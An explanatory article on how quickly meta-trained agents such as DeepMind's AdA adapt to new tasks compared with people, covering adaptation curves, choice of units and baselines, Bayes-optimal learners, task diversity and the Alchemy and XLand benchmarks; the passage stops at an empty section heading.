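# Do agents trained on vast numbers of tasks adapt to new ones as fast as people do, and how is this measured?

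## What it means to adapt as fast as a person

For artificial agents, adaptation means getting better at an unfamiliar task by attempting it. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) reported that the Adaptive Agent (AdA), trained at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, adapted to new problems in a simulated 3D world "as quickly as humans". ARC-AGI-3, a test of machine intelligence built by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of games with no stated rules or goals. In September 2026 the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's general-purpose model needed fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The AdA team measured speed in attempts, while ARC Prize measured it in moves.

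### Agents, tasks and attempts

An agent is a program that, at each step, receives an observation, such as a picture of its surroundings, and picks an action. Some actions bring reward, a number that the task's designer attaches to success. In reinforcement learning (RL), a training procedure adjusts the agent's weights, the numerical settings of its neural network, so that the agent collects more reward. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026), a survey of the methods that led up to AdA, illustrates this with a racing game. The agent sees the track and its own speed, can steer, accelerate or brake, and earns a reward of one for reaching the finish. Reward counts for less the later it arrives, so the agent does better by finishing sooner.

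An agent that has trained only on a dry track may skid off a wet one. Hoppmann and Scholz therefore vary the slipperiness, and each level of it is a separate task. A task is an environment with its own rules and starting point, plus something that earns reward. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains one agent on many such tasks. The agent has to learn general driving skills, and also how to find out how slippery the current track is and adjust to it. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the aim as learning new tasks from the same family with as few interactions as possible.

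AdA's tasks came from a task generator, a program that combines a fixed set of parts, including terrain, coloured shapes, a goal, and rules under which some objects vanish and others appear. In one task, which Bauer and colleagues wrote by hand from the same kinds of parts, the player must hold a black cube that does not exist at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. A newcomer, however skilled, cannot know the right combination in advance and has to experiment, and a wrong experiment can ruin the attempt.

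A trial is one attempt at a task, lasting between 10 and 40 seconds in AdA's world. An episode is a run of several trials on the same task. The task returns to its starting state after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory until the episode ends. Some papers swap the two words. *Simple Embodied Language Learning as a Byproduct of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for instance, calls the whole run a trial and each attempt an episode. Bauer and colleagues preferred the usage given here because it fits the way researchers describe behavioural experiments with people.

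A fair test needs held-out tasks, meaning tasks kept out of training. For AdA, the team drew 1,000 from the same generator as the training tasks and rejected any whose combination of goal and rules also occurred in the training set. Each of these tasks is a new combination of familiar parts, like a track whose exact slipperiness is new to the driver. Hoppmann and Scholz reserve the term "out-of-distribution" for a more demanding test, on tasks from outside the family the agent trained on.

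AdA's weights stay fixed during the test. The agent keeps what it learns about a new task in its memory, a store of recent experience that its network uses to choose each action. Researchers call this in-context adaptation. The alternative is retraining, or fine-tuning, which changes the weights to suit the new task. Some meta-learning methods do this after preparing the weights in advance so that a few small changes are enough. In-context adaptation can also use memory outside the network. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that trains no weights on the test games. Its language model tests guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves, then writes the confirmed rules and the discarded guesses into files.

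### Reading an adaptation curve

Researchers test whether an agent adapts by giving it different numbers of trials and comparing the results. Bauer and colleagues ran AdA in episodes of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 trials and recorded the reward from the last trial only. Plotting this reward against the number of trials allowed gives an adaptation curve. Each point comes from a new episode, and the agent is told how many trials it will get, so it can explore in the early ones without lowering its score. If the curve rises, the agent is using what happened in earlier trials.

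The leftmost point of the curve is the zero-shot score, which comes from an episode with a single trial. Bauer and colleagues use it to measure generalisation, or how well existing skill carries over to a new task. Adaptation is the improvement from that point on. An invented example shows why the two need separate treatment. Agents A and B attempt the same held-out task, scored from 0 to 1.

| Trials allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
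|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agent B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

A gained 0.02 over eight trials and B gained 0.60, although they look equal in the last column. Perhaps A trained on tasks so close to this one that it had nothing left to learn, whereas B clearly learned something during the test. Hoppmann and Scholz complain that many papers use "performance" to mean only the final test score and leave readers to find the speed of adaptation, the slope of the curve, in a graph.

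A may be able to adapt even though its line is flat. It starts at 0.78, which leaves little room to improve, so only a task on which it starts badly would show whether it can adapt. Learning can also happen within a trial. AdA takes up to 300 steps in a 40-second trial, which is enough to try a wrong combination, notice the mistake, and recover. A zero-shot score can therefore include some adaptation that the curve does not separate out. ARC-AGI-3 relies on this kind of learning, since it counts a player's moves from first contact with a game. A high zero-shot score is good evidence of adaptation only on tasks that nobody could complete without discovering something during the trial.

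Scoring only the last trial is also a choice. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another measure, the total reward over the first k attempts. If A and B scored what the table shows in a single episode of eight trials, A would total 6.36 and B 4.79. B's early failures lower its total considerably but don't affect its last-trial score. The total suits a robot that breaks crockery while it learns, but the last-trial score is usually enough for a video game.

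Nobody can wipe a human player's memory between episodes, so each person in the AdA study attempted a given task with only one number of trials. The human curve for a task therefore joins points from different people.

### What "timescale" can count

Now suppose we compare how quickly A and B reach a score of 0.70. A needs one trial and B needs five. Every trial lasts 40 seconds, but A acts 300 times per trial and B acts only 50 times. A's network also does ten times as much computing per action as B's, and A has trained on a thousand times as many tasks.

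| What is counted | Agent A | Agent B | Less needed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1 | 5 | A |
| Seconds of play | 40 | 200 | A |
| Actions | 300 | 250 | B |
| Computation during the test (B's cost per action = 1) | 3,000 | 250 | B |
| Tasks met in training | 1 billion | 1 million | B |

Nothing about the two agents' behaviour differs from row to row. Only the unit changes, and with it the winner.

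Trials are the traditional unit in meta-RL. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* compares them to the few labelled pictures from which an image classifier learns a new category. Trials are easy to count, but a 40-second trial gives a player four times as much experience as a 10-second one. Hoppmann and Scholz similarly distinguish adaptation speed, which is improvement per round of learning regardless of how much data each round contains, from sample efficiency, which is improvement per unit of data. In RL, that unit is usually a time step in the environment.

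Measuring adaptation in seconds comes closest to the everyday sense of "human timescale", and AdA does adapt within minutes of play. But play time excludes the unlimited time that human players in the AdA study had before each trial to read the goal and any visible rules. Clock time matters even less in a turn-based game, because nothing moves until the player does. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people's attempts at its games had a median length of 7.4 minutes, but the official score ignores duration.

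That score counts actions. The foundation considered data, time, computation and risk as resources that an intelligent player should save, then made what it calls the "opinionated decision" to fold them all into a count of moves. The count is useful because it penalises trying everything blindly and applies to a person and a program alike. But it leaves out reasoning steps, tool calls and retries inside the model, so a player that deliberates for an hour over every move scores the same as one that moves at once, if both make the same number of moves. Computation during the test therefore needs to be counted separately.

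Experience before the test is harder to compare between agents and people. AdA's training drew on a pool of 25 billion tasks, and the single-player version trained for 100 billion steps, while an adult playing the same game brings a lifetime of handling objects. The narrow claim that an agent adapts as fast as a person at test time can be true regardless of prior experience. But that experience matters for a broader claim about intelligence, which François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, defines as efficiency in acquiring skills.

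### Four yardsticks for a score

A raw score means little until something stands beside it. In AdA's world an agent earns reward on every frame in which its goal holds, so 50 points may be excellent on one task and poor on the next. The usual remedy is to fix two reference results, a low one L and a high one H, and to place the raw score S between them:

normalised score = (S − L) / (H − L)

A player gets 0 at the low reference and 1 at the high reference. The formula also works for counts where fewer is better, since both differences then change sign. The references commonly come from a random player, a person, an ideal observer, or an agent fine-tuned on the test tasks.

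Another invented task shows what each contributes. Each room has four switches, one of which opens the door. The rooms look different, and the right switch varies unpredictably between them. The score is the number of presses a newcomer needs to open the door.

A random player, who may press the same dead switch twice, needs 4 presses on average. This is the natural low reference because it shows how well a player can do without learning anything. ARC-AGI-3 aims to keep random success close to zero, with a limit of one win in 10,000 tries per level, although random play sometimes solves the easy opening levels.

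Suppose people average 3 presses in the room and the agent averages 2.8. With the random player as L and people as H, the agent's normalised score is (2.8 − 4) / (3 − 4) = 1.2, which is above the human score of 1. The result depends on which statistic represents people. If five people finish a game level in 10, 12, 20, 30 and 60 moves, an agent that takes 16 beats the median person but not the second best. ARC Prize first used the second-best player as its human baseline and later switched to the median. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives luck as a reason. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the minimum number of moves out of reach, and with such a tight baseline that choice could largely determine the score.

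An ideal observer is a theoretical player that knows how the rooms are generated and makes the best possible use of every observation. It never repeats a dead switch, so it needs (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5 presses on average, and no player new to a room can average fewer. Against this reference, the agent's better-than-human play scores (2.8 − 4) / (2.5 − 4) = 0.8, where 1 is the best possible. Using this reference requires working out the ideal strategy, which is practical only when the task family is small and fully specified.

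An agent fine-tuned on the test tasks has already seen these rooms in training, so it can recognise each one and press the right switch at once. This makes H equal to 1 and the tested agent's score (2.8 − 4) / (1 − 4) = 0.4. The target is unreachable on a first trial, because a newcomer cannot know which switch works, but it is reasonable by the eighth, when any player with a working memory should also need only one press. Bauer and colleagues scored AdA this way, setting L at zero and H at the best last-trial reward that a fine-tuned copy of AdA obtained with up to 13 trials. Scores can exceed 1, either through noise or because the fine-tuned copy was not the best possible player. Human players were scored with the same formula, so a person who scored 0.5 earned half as much reward as the fine-tuned agent.

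Normalising scores puts every task on one scale, but it does not make the tasks equivalent. Hoppmann and Scholz point out that reward functions can encode quite different objectives, and that rescaling does not give their rewards the same distribution. On one task a score of 0.5 may be easy to reach and hard to exceed, while on another almost every player may end up near 0 or near 1. Bauer and colleagues reported percentiles across tasks instead of averages, partly so that a few outlying tasks would not dominate the results. If the 20th-percentile score is 0.5, the agent scored at least 0.5 on 80% of the tasks.

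## What theory predicts, and tests against the best possible learner

The theory of meta-RL predicts that an agent trained for long enough becomes the best possible learner for the kind of task it trained on. It predicts much less about other tasks. Researchers have checked both points on problems small enough that they could calculate the best possible play.

### Why training on many tasks produces a learner

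*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describe the method. Both teams trained a recurrent network, a neural network whose internal state carries over from one step to the next. This state served as the agent's memory for the length of an episode. The network's inputs included its last action and the resulting reward.

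An ordinary RL procedure adjusted the weights so as to maximise this quantity:

J = average, over tasks drawn from p, of the total reward in an episode

Here p is the task distribution, or how often the generator produces each task. The total covers every trial in an episode, and Duan's team counted later rewards slightly less.

J has no term for learning, but learning is the way to raise it. The agent isn't told which task it faces, so a network that ignores its history can at best do what works best on average across tasks. To earn more, it has to let earlier events change its later actions. Training therefore favours weights that make the network store useful information in its internal state and act on it, which results in in-context adaptation.

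Hoppmann and Scholz explain that the same objective rewards exploration, because an agent that must maximise reward over several attempts gains by investigating the task as early as it can. Wang's team tested this with a bandit, a row of levers that pay out at rates the player has to discover. Nine levers paid 1 and one paid 5. An eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount showed which lever paid 5. Pulling the eleventh lever first earns 0.55 on average, against 1.4 for any other lever, but it guarantees 5 on each of the four remaining pulls. The trained agent learned to pull it first. By the same logic, an agent should explore more when it has more trials in which to use what it finds, but AdA does not.

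How good can such an agent become? Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, answer with an argument about what the agent can and cannot tell apart. Take every training episode in which the agent has seen exactly the same history h. These episodes come from different tasks, in proportions that follow Bayes' rule:

P(task | h) is proportional to p(task) × P(h | task)

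The agent can't distinguish these episodes, so it has to respond to all of them in the same way. To maximise J, it must choose the response that does best on average across this mixture, counting the immediate reward and the value of what it will learn. An agent that does this for every history is called Bayes-optimal for p. It is the ideal observer for the training tasks, and p is its prior, or what it expects before it has seen anything. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network, because the training data already arrive in the proportions the rule would give.

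Coin tossing shows what the memory has to hold. Suppose each episode brings a new coin, and every bias is equally likely. After n tosses with k heads, the best estimate of the chance of heads is (k + 1) / (n + 2). A player needs to remember only the numbers of heads and tails, since heads-tails and tails-heads lead to the same prediction. Ortega's team trained a small recurrent network on such coins and found that its internal states, when plotted, formed nearly the same grid as the pairs of counts.

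Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, systematically compared trained networks with known optimal strategies on ten prediction tasks and four two-lever bandits. They trained ten networks on each task. On the prediction tasks, they measured how far the networks' forecasts were from the optimal ones. On the bandits, they compared rewards, because several strategies can be equally good. Over 500 test episodes of 20 steps, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal strategies. Separate training runs began with different behaviour but converged on the same behaviour.

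The team also trained a second network to translate between the internal states of the trained network and those of the optimal player. Translation from the trained network to the optimal player worked well, but the reverse was less accurate on some tasks, probably because the trained network stored the order of events as well as the counts. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks often had states that translated closely, so a close match between states is weak evidence by itself, and the match in behaviour is more convincing.

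All this depends on training reaching the maximum of J, and on a network large enough to represent the best strategy. Duan's team found a case where training fell short. They compared their agent with the Gittins index, a method that is optimal for a closely related version of the bandit problem. With 10 levers and 100 pulls, the agent averaged 83.5 wins and the Gittins index 82.8. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, the agent averaged 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. The network matched the Gittins index when the team trained it to imitate that method's choices, so it could represent a better strategy than the one the RL procedure found.

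### When the prior is wrong

A Bayes-optimal player is optimal for one distribution of tasks. What it does elsewhere depends on its prior, as an invented bandit shows.

Each task has a left and a right lever, and an episode lasts 20 pulls. Each pull wins either 1 or nothing. In training, the left lever's chance of winning comes from a Beta(8, 2) distribution and the right lever's from Beta(2, 8). A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior works roughly like a record of *a* past wins and *b* past losses. The player expects a lever to win with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*), then adds 1 to *a* after a win or to *b* after a loss. So it starts out expecting 0.8 from the left lever and 0.2 from the right.

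On tasks like those in training, the optimal player pulls left every time and wins 16 times on average, so it looks like an expert from the first pull.

Now suppose the test tasks come from a different distribution, in which the two levers' win rates are swapped. The player still begins on the left, which now wins only a fifth of the time. Even if it loses every pull, its estimate for the left lever falls only to 8/15 = 0.53 after five losses, 8/20 = 0.40 after ten and 8/29 = 0.28 after nineteen. Its estimate for the right lever stays at 0.20 because it has never tried it. It expects that trying the right lever would lose more wins than the information could gain in the remaining pulls. So the player pulls left all 20 times and wins 4 times on average, while a player with the correct prior would win 16.

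A third player, trained on levers of every quality, holds a Beta(1, 1) prior for both levers. One loss on the left lever lowers its estimate for that lever to 1/3, below the 1/2 it expects from the right, so it switches at once. It adapts much faster on the swapped tasks, but on the original tasks it has to learn what the first player already knew.

Theory thus predicts that agents will adapt quickly when training has given them the right prior, and slowly or mistakenly when it has given them a wrong one. Wang's bandit experiments support this prediction. The team trained agents on several families of two-lever tasks and tested them on every pairing of training and test family. In some families, the two levers' win probabilities added up to 1, so if one lever won with probability 0.9, the other won with probability 0.1. An agent that knows this needs very little evidence to identify the better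 lever. After a single win on the left, the odds are nine to one that the left lever is better, and the expected payoff of pulling it again rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After a single loss on the left, the odds are nine to one that the right lever is better.

Agents trained on mirrored levers did about as well as the Gittins index on mirrored tasks, and better than agents trained on independent levers. On independent levers the ranking reversed, because one lever's results no longer gave information about the other. But agents trained only on the pair 0.9 and 0.1, or only on 0.75 and 0.25, also did well on mirrored levers of every other strength. Agents trained only on the hardest pair, 0.6 and 0.4, transferred poorly.

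An agent whose training doesn't match its new task may also be unable to notice its mistake. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew the odds. They don't become more careful when they meet something their training never covered, whereas people tend to avoid gambles with unknown odds. The paper changes the training to make agents sensitive to such gaps, which suggests that the weakness comes from the usual training objective and isn't inherent to networks with memory.

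### How many training tasks are enough

Taken literally, the theory predicts that agents will adapt poorly to new tasks. A training set of a million tasks is also a distribution, and the Bayes-optimal player for it assumes that every task is one of that million. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested whether real networks behave this way, using a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and a regression problem from elementary statistics.

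Each task in their study is a hidden list of eight weights. Each example gives eight input numbers and a target, which is the weighted sum of the inputs plus some noise. The network sees up to 16 examples and predicts each target from the examples before it. The team trained the network on a fixed set of M weight lists, then tested it on new lists from the same bell-curve distribution.

Two calculated predictors serve as references. The first, the memoriser, assumes that the hidden weights are one of the M training lists, and it has the lowest achievable training error. The second, the generalist, assumes that the weights could be any list from the bell curve. It uses ridge regression, a standard method of fitting a line to noisy data, and makes the best possible predictions on fresh lists.

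With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memoriser and did badly on fresh lists. As the number of tasks grew, it moved towards the generalist, and did so with far fewer tasks than the memoriser's own predictions needed. The team placed the threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more training examples from the same tasks generally made the network more like the memoriser. Above it, more examples made the network more like the generalist. The memoriser would have had a lower training error, so the network learned new tasks well because it did not reach the optimum of its training objective.

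To check whether the network had just not trained long enough to memorise, the researchers gave a smaller network four times as many training steps. Its threshold did not move. When they varied the problem, the threshold roughly doubled each time the number of weights in the problem doubled, from about 2^14 tasks for 8 weights to 2^16 for 32. This growth is slow, given that the space of possible tasks expands exponentially. In small networks, more capacity raised the threshold. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, lowered it but also reduced accuracy.

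Later work has found the same change in other toy problems. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), for example, reports it both in regression and in guessing draws from urns. Researchers agree less about whether the general solution lasts. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) describes a network whose error on new tasks rises during training when the tasks are few and falls steadily when they are many. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes a critical diversity above which a network settles on the general solution and never memorises. But in the model analysed by *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), the general solution appears first and eventually gives way to a specialised one. Greater diversity lengthens the time between the two but does not prevent the switch. If this holds more broadly,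 how well an agent adapts will depend on when its training stopped as well as on the number of tasks.

Raventós's fresh lists came from the same bell curve as the training lists, much as AdA's held-out tasks came from the same generator. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, studied tasks from a region not covered in training. They treated each list of ten weights as a point on the surface of a sphere in ten-dimensional space. They drew training tasks only from a cap around one pole and varied the cap's width, measured as an angle from that pole. At 180° the cap covers the whole sphere.

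Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Networks trained on wider caps did almost equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. With noisy targets, the transition moved to about 135°. The Bayes-optimal player for the training cap cannot do equally well everywhere, because its estimate always stays inside the cap.

In ten dimensions, a 120° cap contains about 94% of all directions, so training across it leaves out only a small region. But the threshold was about the same in three dimensions, where the cap contains 75%, so coverage alone doesn't explain it. Goddard's team trained 480 networks on between 4 and 2,048 tasks at different cap widths, and only those trained on enough tasks with enough spread generalised everywhere. With few examples to go on, networks trained on narrow caps beat ordinary least squares, the standard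 general-purpose method, on tasks inside their cap because they had a correct prior, as in the bandit.

The networks fail on other changes of task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, tested transformers on kinds of mathematical function absent from training. The networks tended to choose a function learned in training that fit the examples as closely as possible. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reports success in regions of the task space that had zero probability in training, but the tasks there again shared a structure with the training tasks. The two results are compatible, because a network can extend a familiar kind of rule to new values and still fail on a new kind of rule.

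These thresholds can't be converted into a number of tasks for an agent like AdA. In regression the experimenter supplies the examples, whereas an agent has to find its own evidence and may never try the action that would reveal the rule. Regression tasks also have a natural measure of similarity, the angle between them. Nobody has an equivalent for 3D worlds with goals and hidden rules, so it is unclear whether AdA's pool of 25 billion tasks corresponds to a wide cap or to a dense sample of a narrow one. For agents too, a count of tasks is of little use without some measure of their spread.

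The closest evidence on agents comes from *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026), which varied task diversity in an environment called Banyan. The agents kept training after the tasks changed, so the study measures learning by weight changes as well as transfer. With more diversity, performance dropped less when the tasks changed. Over a sequence of such changes, a small amount of diversity helped later learning, but a large amount hindered it.

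### Alchemy and its ideal observer

Regression and bandits are simple enough to solve on paper, but they are very different from AdA's world. Wang, King and colleagues (2021) built *Alchemy*, a richer video game for which the best possible play can still be calculated. In each 60-second trial, the player stands at a table with three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. Dipping a stone in a potion may change the stone's size, colour or shape, and with them its value, which is −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. The player scores by dropping stones into the cauldron.

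The effects of the potions follow a hidden "chemistry", which stays the same for the ten trials of an episode and then changes. There are 167,424 possible chemistries, and they share some regularities that an experienced player can exploit. Potions of one colour always have the same effect within an episode, and colours come in fixed pairs with opposite effects. If red makes stones larger, green makes them smaller, so a player who has tried one doesn't need to test the other.

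The ideal observer is given these regularities. It keeps a list of all chemistries consistent with what it has seen, and searches for the actions that bring the most reward by the end of the current trial. Planning across all ten trials would take too much computation, but the team found that one trial usually reveals most of the chemistry. The other two reference players are an oracle, which is given the chemistry from the start, and a random heuristic, which picks a stone and dips it in potions at random until the stone is worth 15 points, then moves on to the next.

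The team trained two strong agents of the time, IMPALA and VMPO, and trained VMPO again on a symbolic version that replaces the 3D scene with a list of the stones and potions. The last column below gives the normalised score from the previous section, where the random heuristic scores 0 and the ideal observer scores 1.

| Player | Mean episode score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA, 3D version | 140.2 | −0.04 |
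| Random heuristic | 145.7 | 0 |
| VMPO, symbolic version | 155.4 | 0.07 |
| VMPO, 3D version | 156.2 | 0.08 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 | 1 |
| Oracle | 288.5 | 1.03 |

The agents had learned to handle stones and potions, but hardly anything about chemistries. A wrong prior can't explain this, because the test episodes came from the same generator as the training episodes. Lack of practice is also an unlikely reason, since the symbolic agent trained on a billion episodes, or about 6,000 for every possible chemistry. This was the most favourable case for the theory, and training still ended far from the optimum.

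The researchers could calculate what a player ought to know at each moment, so they could tell that VMPO failed to use evidence it had already gathered. Its random dipping had uncovered enough to identify the chemistry almost completely, yet it used as many potions in the tenth trial as in the first, whereas the ideal observer used fewer in the tenth. A model that ignores the opposite pairs also fitted VMPO's choices better than one that uses them.

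Next the team added the true chemistry to the symbolic agent's input, and the agent's score rose almost to the ideal observer's. When the input instead listed the chemistries that were still possible, the score rose somewhat less, and the agent began to save potions in later trials. So the agent could plan well when it didn't have to infer the chemistry itself. In the 3D version, the same hints helped less until the agent also received the symbolic description of the scene. It seems to have had trouble connecting facts about the chemistry to the objects in view.

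The most informative change was to require the agent, during training, to also predict how many stones and potions of each kind were present and what the chemistry was. The symbolic agent's score then approached the ideal observer's, even though the agent received no extra information at test time. The network could therefore learn to infer a chemistry, but reward alone had not taught it to. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a follow-up, also reports significant improvements on the symbolic version, using an agent that learns a model of the game and searches ahead in it. The 2021 scores thus reflect particular ways of training, not a limit on what agents with memory can do.

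A human baseline could not have supported this diagnosis. If typical first-time players had scored 150, both VMPO agents would have counted as better than human, and the scores would not have shown that the agents had missed nearly everything there was to learn. The ideal observer shows how much reward the available evidence makes possible, and can also help distinguish a player that fails to gather evidence from one that fails to use it. People's scores also depend on hand-eye coordination, motivation and expectations from everyday life, which psychologists have to measure in separate experiments.

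The ideal observer's score does not indicate how well people would do. Wang's team reports only informal human tests of Alchemy, in which motivated players reached high scores with enough practice.

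## Tests on new tasks from the same generator

Alchemy is a single game with many hidden chemistries. In the same year, another DeepMind team introduced XLand, a simulated 3D world in which the goal and the terrain also change from task to task. Nobody has calculated the best possible play in XLand, so researchers judge an agent by its scores on tasks they kept out of training.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) described the first version, which places up to three players in a landscape of ramps and raised floors with movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. Each player sees its own goal, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, and has two minutes to act. After training on about 700,000 games, the agent attempted held-out tasks without practice. It earned some reward on every evaluation task that people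 can solve. It also did well at versions of Hide and Seek and Capture the Flag, which it had not played in training.

These are zero-shot scores, and the agent had little to find out during the test. It knew its goal, and objects obeyed the same physics in every task, so the main unknowns were the map and the other players. Capture the Flag was new to the agent, but it used the same cubes, floors and relations as other goals. In XLand's goal language, one version of the game requires the black cube to be on the blue floor and not on the red floor.

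### Hidden rules in XLand 2.0

AdA plays a later version, XLand 2.0, which adds rules that make objects vanish or appear. These rules differ from task to task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes each rule as a condition and a result, an idea partly inspired by Alchemy. For example, if a yellow sphere comes within a metre of a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. A rule can also make the objects vanish without replacing them.

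The generator builds a single-player task backwards from a random goal, such as holding a black cube. It adds one to four rules that the player has to trigger in sequence to obtain the objects in the goal. It places the ingredients for the first rule in the world, along with up to ten distractors. Then it adds dead ends, which are rules that use up objects and leave only distractors behind. A player that triggers every rule it can may make the task impossible until the next trial. Finally, the generator hides some of the information, which may be a whole rule, one object wherever it occurs in the rules, or the relation that triggers a rule.

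The black-cube task described earlier, which the team calls Wrong Pair Disappears, shows how much a player can learn from failing. In an easier variant, the player sees the two rules in this form:

touching(?1, ?2) → black cube

touching(?3, ?2) → nothing

Each number stands for an object that the player has to identify. In the original task, the player knows only that two rules exist.

Suppose the three unknown objects are the only ones in the world. A and B make the cube, B and C destroy each other, and A and C have no effect. A newcomer to the easier variant can't tell the pairs apart, so it has a one-in-three chance of trying each pair first. If nothing happens, it can try one of the other two pairs, and half the time it will pick the right one. Its chance of making the cube in the first trial is therefore 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2, and skill can't raise it. A player that forgets everything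 between trials has the same chance in the second trial, but one that remembers which pair destroyed each other can avoid that pair and, with enough time, is certain to succeed.

The real task is harder, because the map has one-way drops and blocks much of the view. In an episode the team published, with 20-second trials, AdA ran into the dead end in the first trial and scored 0. It had to find the right pair to score 13 in the second trial, and it scored 16 in the third by collecting and combining the same objects more efficiently.

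Each reset in XLand 2.0 puts everything back in the same place and randomises only the direction the agent faces, so AdA could improve by learning the map as well as the rules. An adaptation curve therefore reflects both. To show the need to learn the rules, Bauer and colleagues wrote four "Same Signature" tasks. All four start with the same map, the same objects and the same number of hidden rules, so the agent can't distinguish them until it tries something. In one task, two objects of matching colour produce the goal object. In another, the agent has to trigger all three rules, and in a third, two of the three rules are dead ends. No fixed routine works for all four tasks. In the colour-matching task, AdA tried out different objects to find the useful rule.

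### How DeepMind trained AdA

The team generated its training tasks in advance by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. A world is a layout of terrain and objects, and a game is a goal and its rules. The combinations form a pool of 25 billion tasks, but the pool contains only 500,000 different hidden-rule problems, each available in 50,000 worlds.

A training episode lasts one to six trials. At every step, AdA receives the number of trials left, a small first-person image, the goal, any visible rules, and its last action and reward.

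AdA's memory is a Transformer-XL, a type of transformer designed for long sequences. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to compare the current situation with stored records of earlier steps and draw most heavily on the relevant ones. Transformer-XL also keeps some intermediate results from earlier steps, so it can use information from before the stretch it is currently processing. In AdA, this memory has an effective length of 1,800 steps, or six of the longest trials.

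The RL algorithm, Muesli, trains the network to predict as well as act. From the memory's output, the network predicts the next rewards, the total reward still to come, and the probabilities of its own actions, for the current step and the next four. Training moves the reward predictions closer to the actual rewards and raises the probability of actions that seem better than the agent's usual choice. Muesli also limits how much a single estimate can change the agent's behaviour.

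Most randomly drawn tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. The team wanted tasks with high regret, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent actually gets. Since nobody knows the best possible reward, the curriculum estimates regret from the agent's surprise at each step:

surprise = | r + 0.99 × v′ − v |

Here v is the future reward the agent predicted before the step, r is the reward it then received, and v′ is its new prediction. If it expected 5, received 1 and now expects 6 more, the surprise is |1 + 5.94 − 5| = 1.94. The curriculum keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks with high average surprise and trains AdA only on those. It also continually tests fresh tasks from the pool, and a fresh task with higher surprise replaces the archived task with the lowest. Only surprise in the last trial counts. In earlier trials the agent is still exploring,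 so prediction errors are normal, but errors in the last trial suggest it still has something to learn about the task.

AdA also had a teacher, a smaller network that had already trained on XLand 2.0 for 25 billion steps. For its first four billion training steps, AdA chose its own actions while an extra training term pulled its action probabilities towards the teacher's, a method called distillation. AdA then trained without the teacher, up to 100 billion steps in total. The two stages took about five weeks, and AdA was still improving when the team stopped.

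### The results on 1,000 held-out tasks

The main test used the 1,000 held-out tasks described earlier, which also had new maps. To set the top of the scale, Bauer and colleagues took a copy of AdA from partway through its training and fine-tuned it on these tasks until it stopped improving.

| Measure | 1 trial | 13 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with a score above 0.8 | 40% | 72% |
| 20th-percentile score | 0.04 | 0.61 |

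AdA earned some reward on 88% of the tasks when it had only one trial. With more trials, it improved on over 80% of the test set, which is clear evidence of in-context adaptation. The biggest gain came from the second trial, but scores kept rising after that.

On the 40% of tasks where AdA scored above 0.8 from the start, it had little room to improve, like agent A in the earlier example. The low percentiles are more informative. At first, AdA scored at most 0.04 on the hardest fifth of the tasks, which is close to useless. After 13 trials, it scored at least 0.61 on four-fifths of all the tasks. The bottom fifth may contain different tasks in the two measurements, so the rise from 0.04 to 0.61 doesn't measure progress on any one task.

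An agent trained only on single-trial episodes had about the same zero-shot scores as AdA, so training on longer episodes didn't make AdA worse at tasks it could attempt only once.

The scale measures AdA against the best that AdA's own design could reach with direct practice, which isn't very good on some tasks. The fine-tuned copy failed at least two hand-written probe tasks that require the player to bring two objects together without touching them. Unlike the ideal observer in Alchemy, a fine-tuned agent can't expose a failing that every trained agent shares.

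The team also trained a version of AdA for two players with a shared goal, and it improved with practice on almost 90% of its own held-out tasks. On 216 tasks that one player could solve alone, two copies of the agent did much better together than one copy with a partner acting at random. In one hand-written task, a wall separates the players, who have to pass objects over it. With more trials, the two copies learned to divide the work, each adapting to a partner that was also changing.

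### What the improvement depended on

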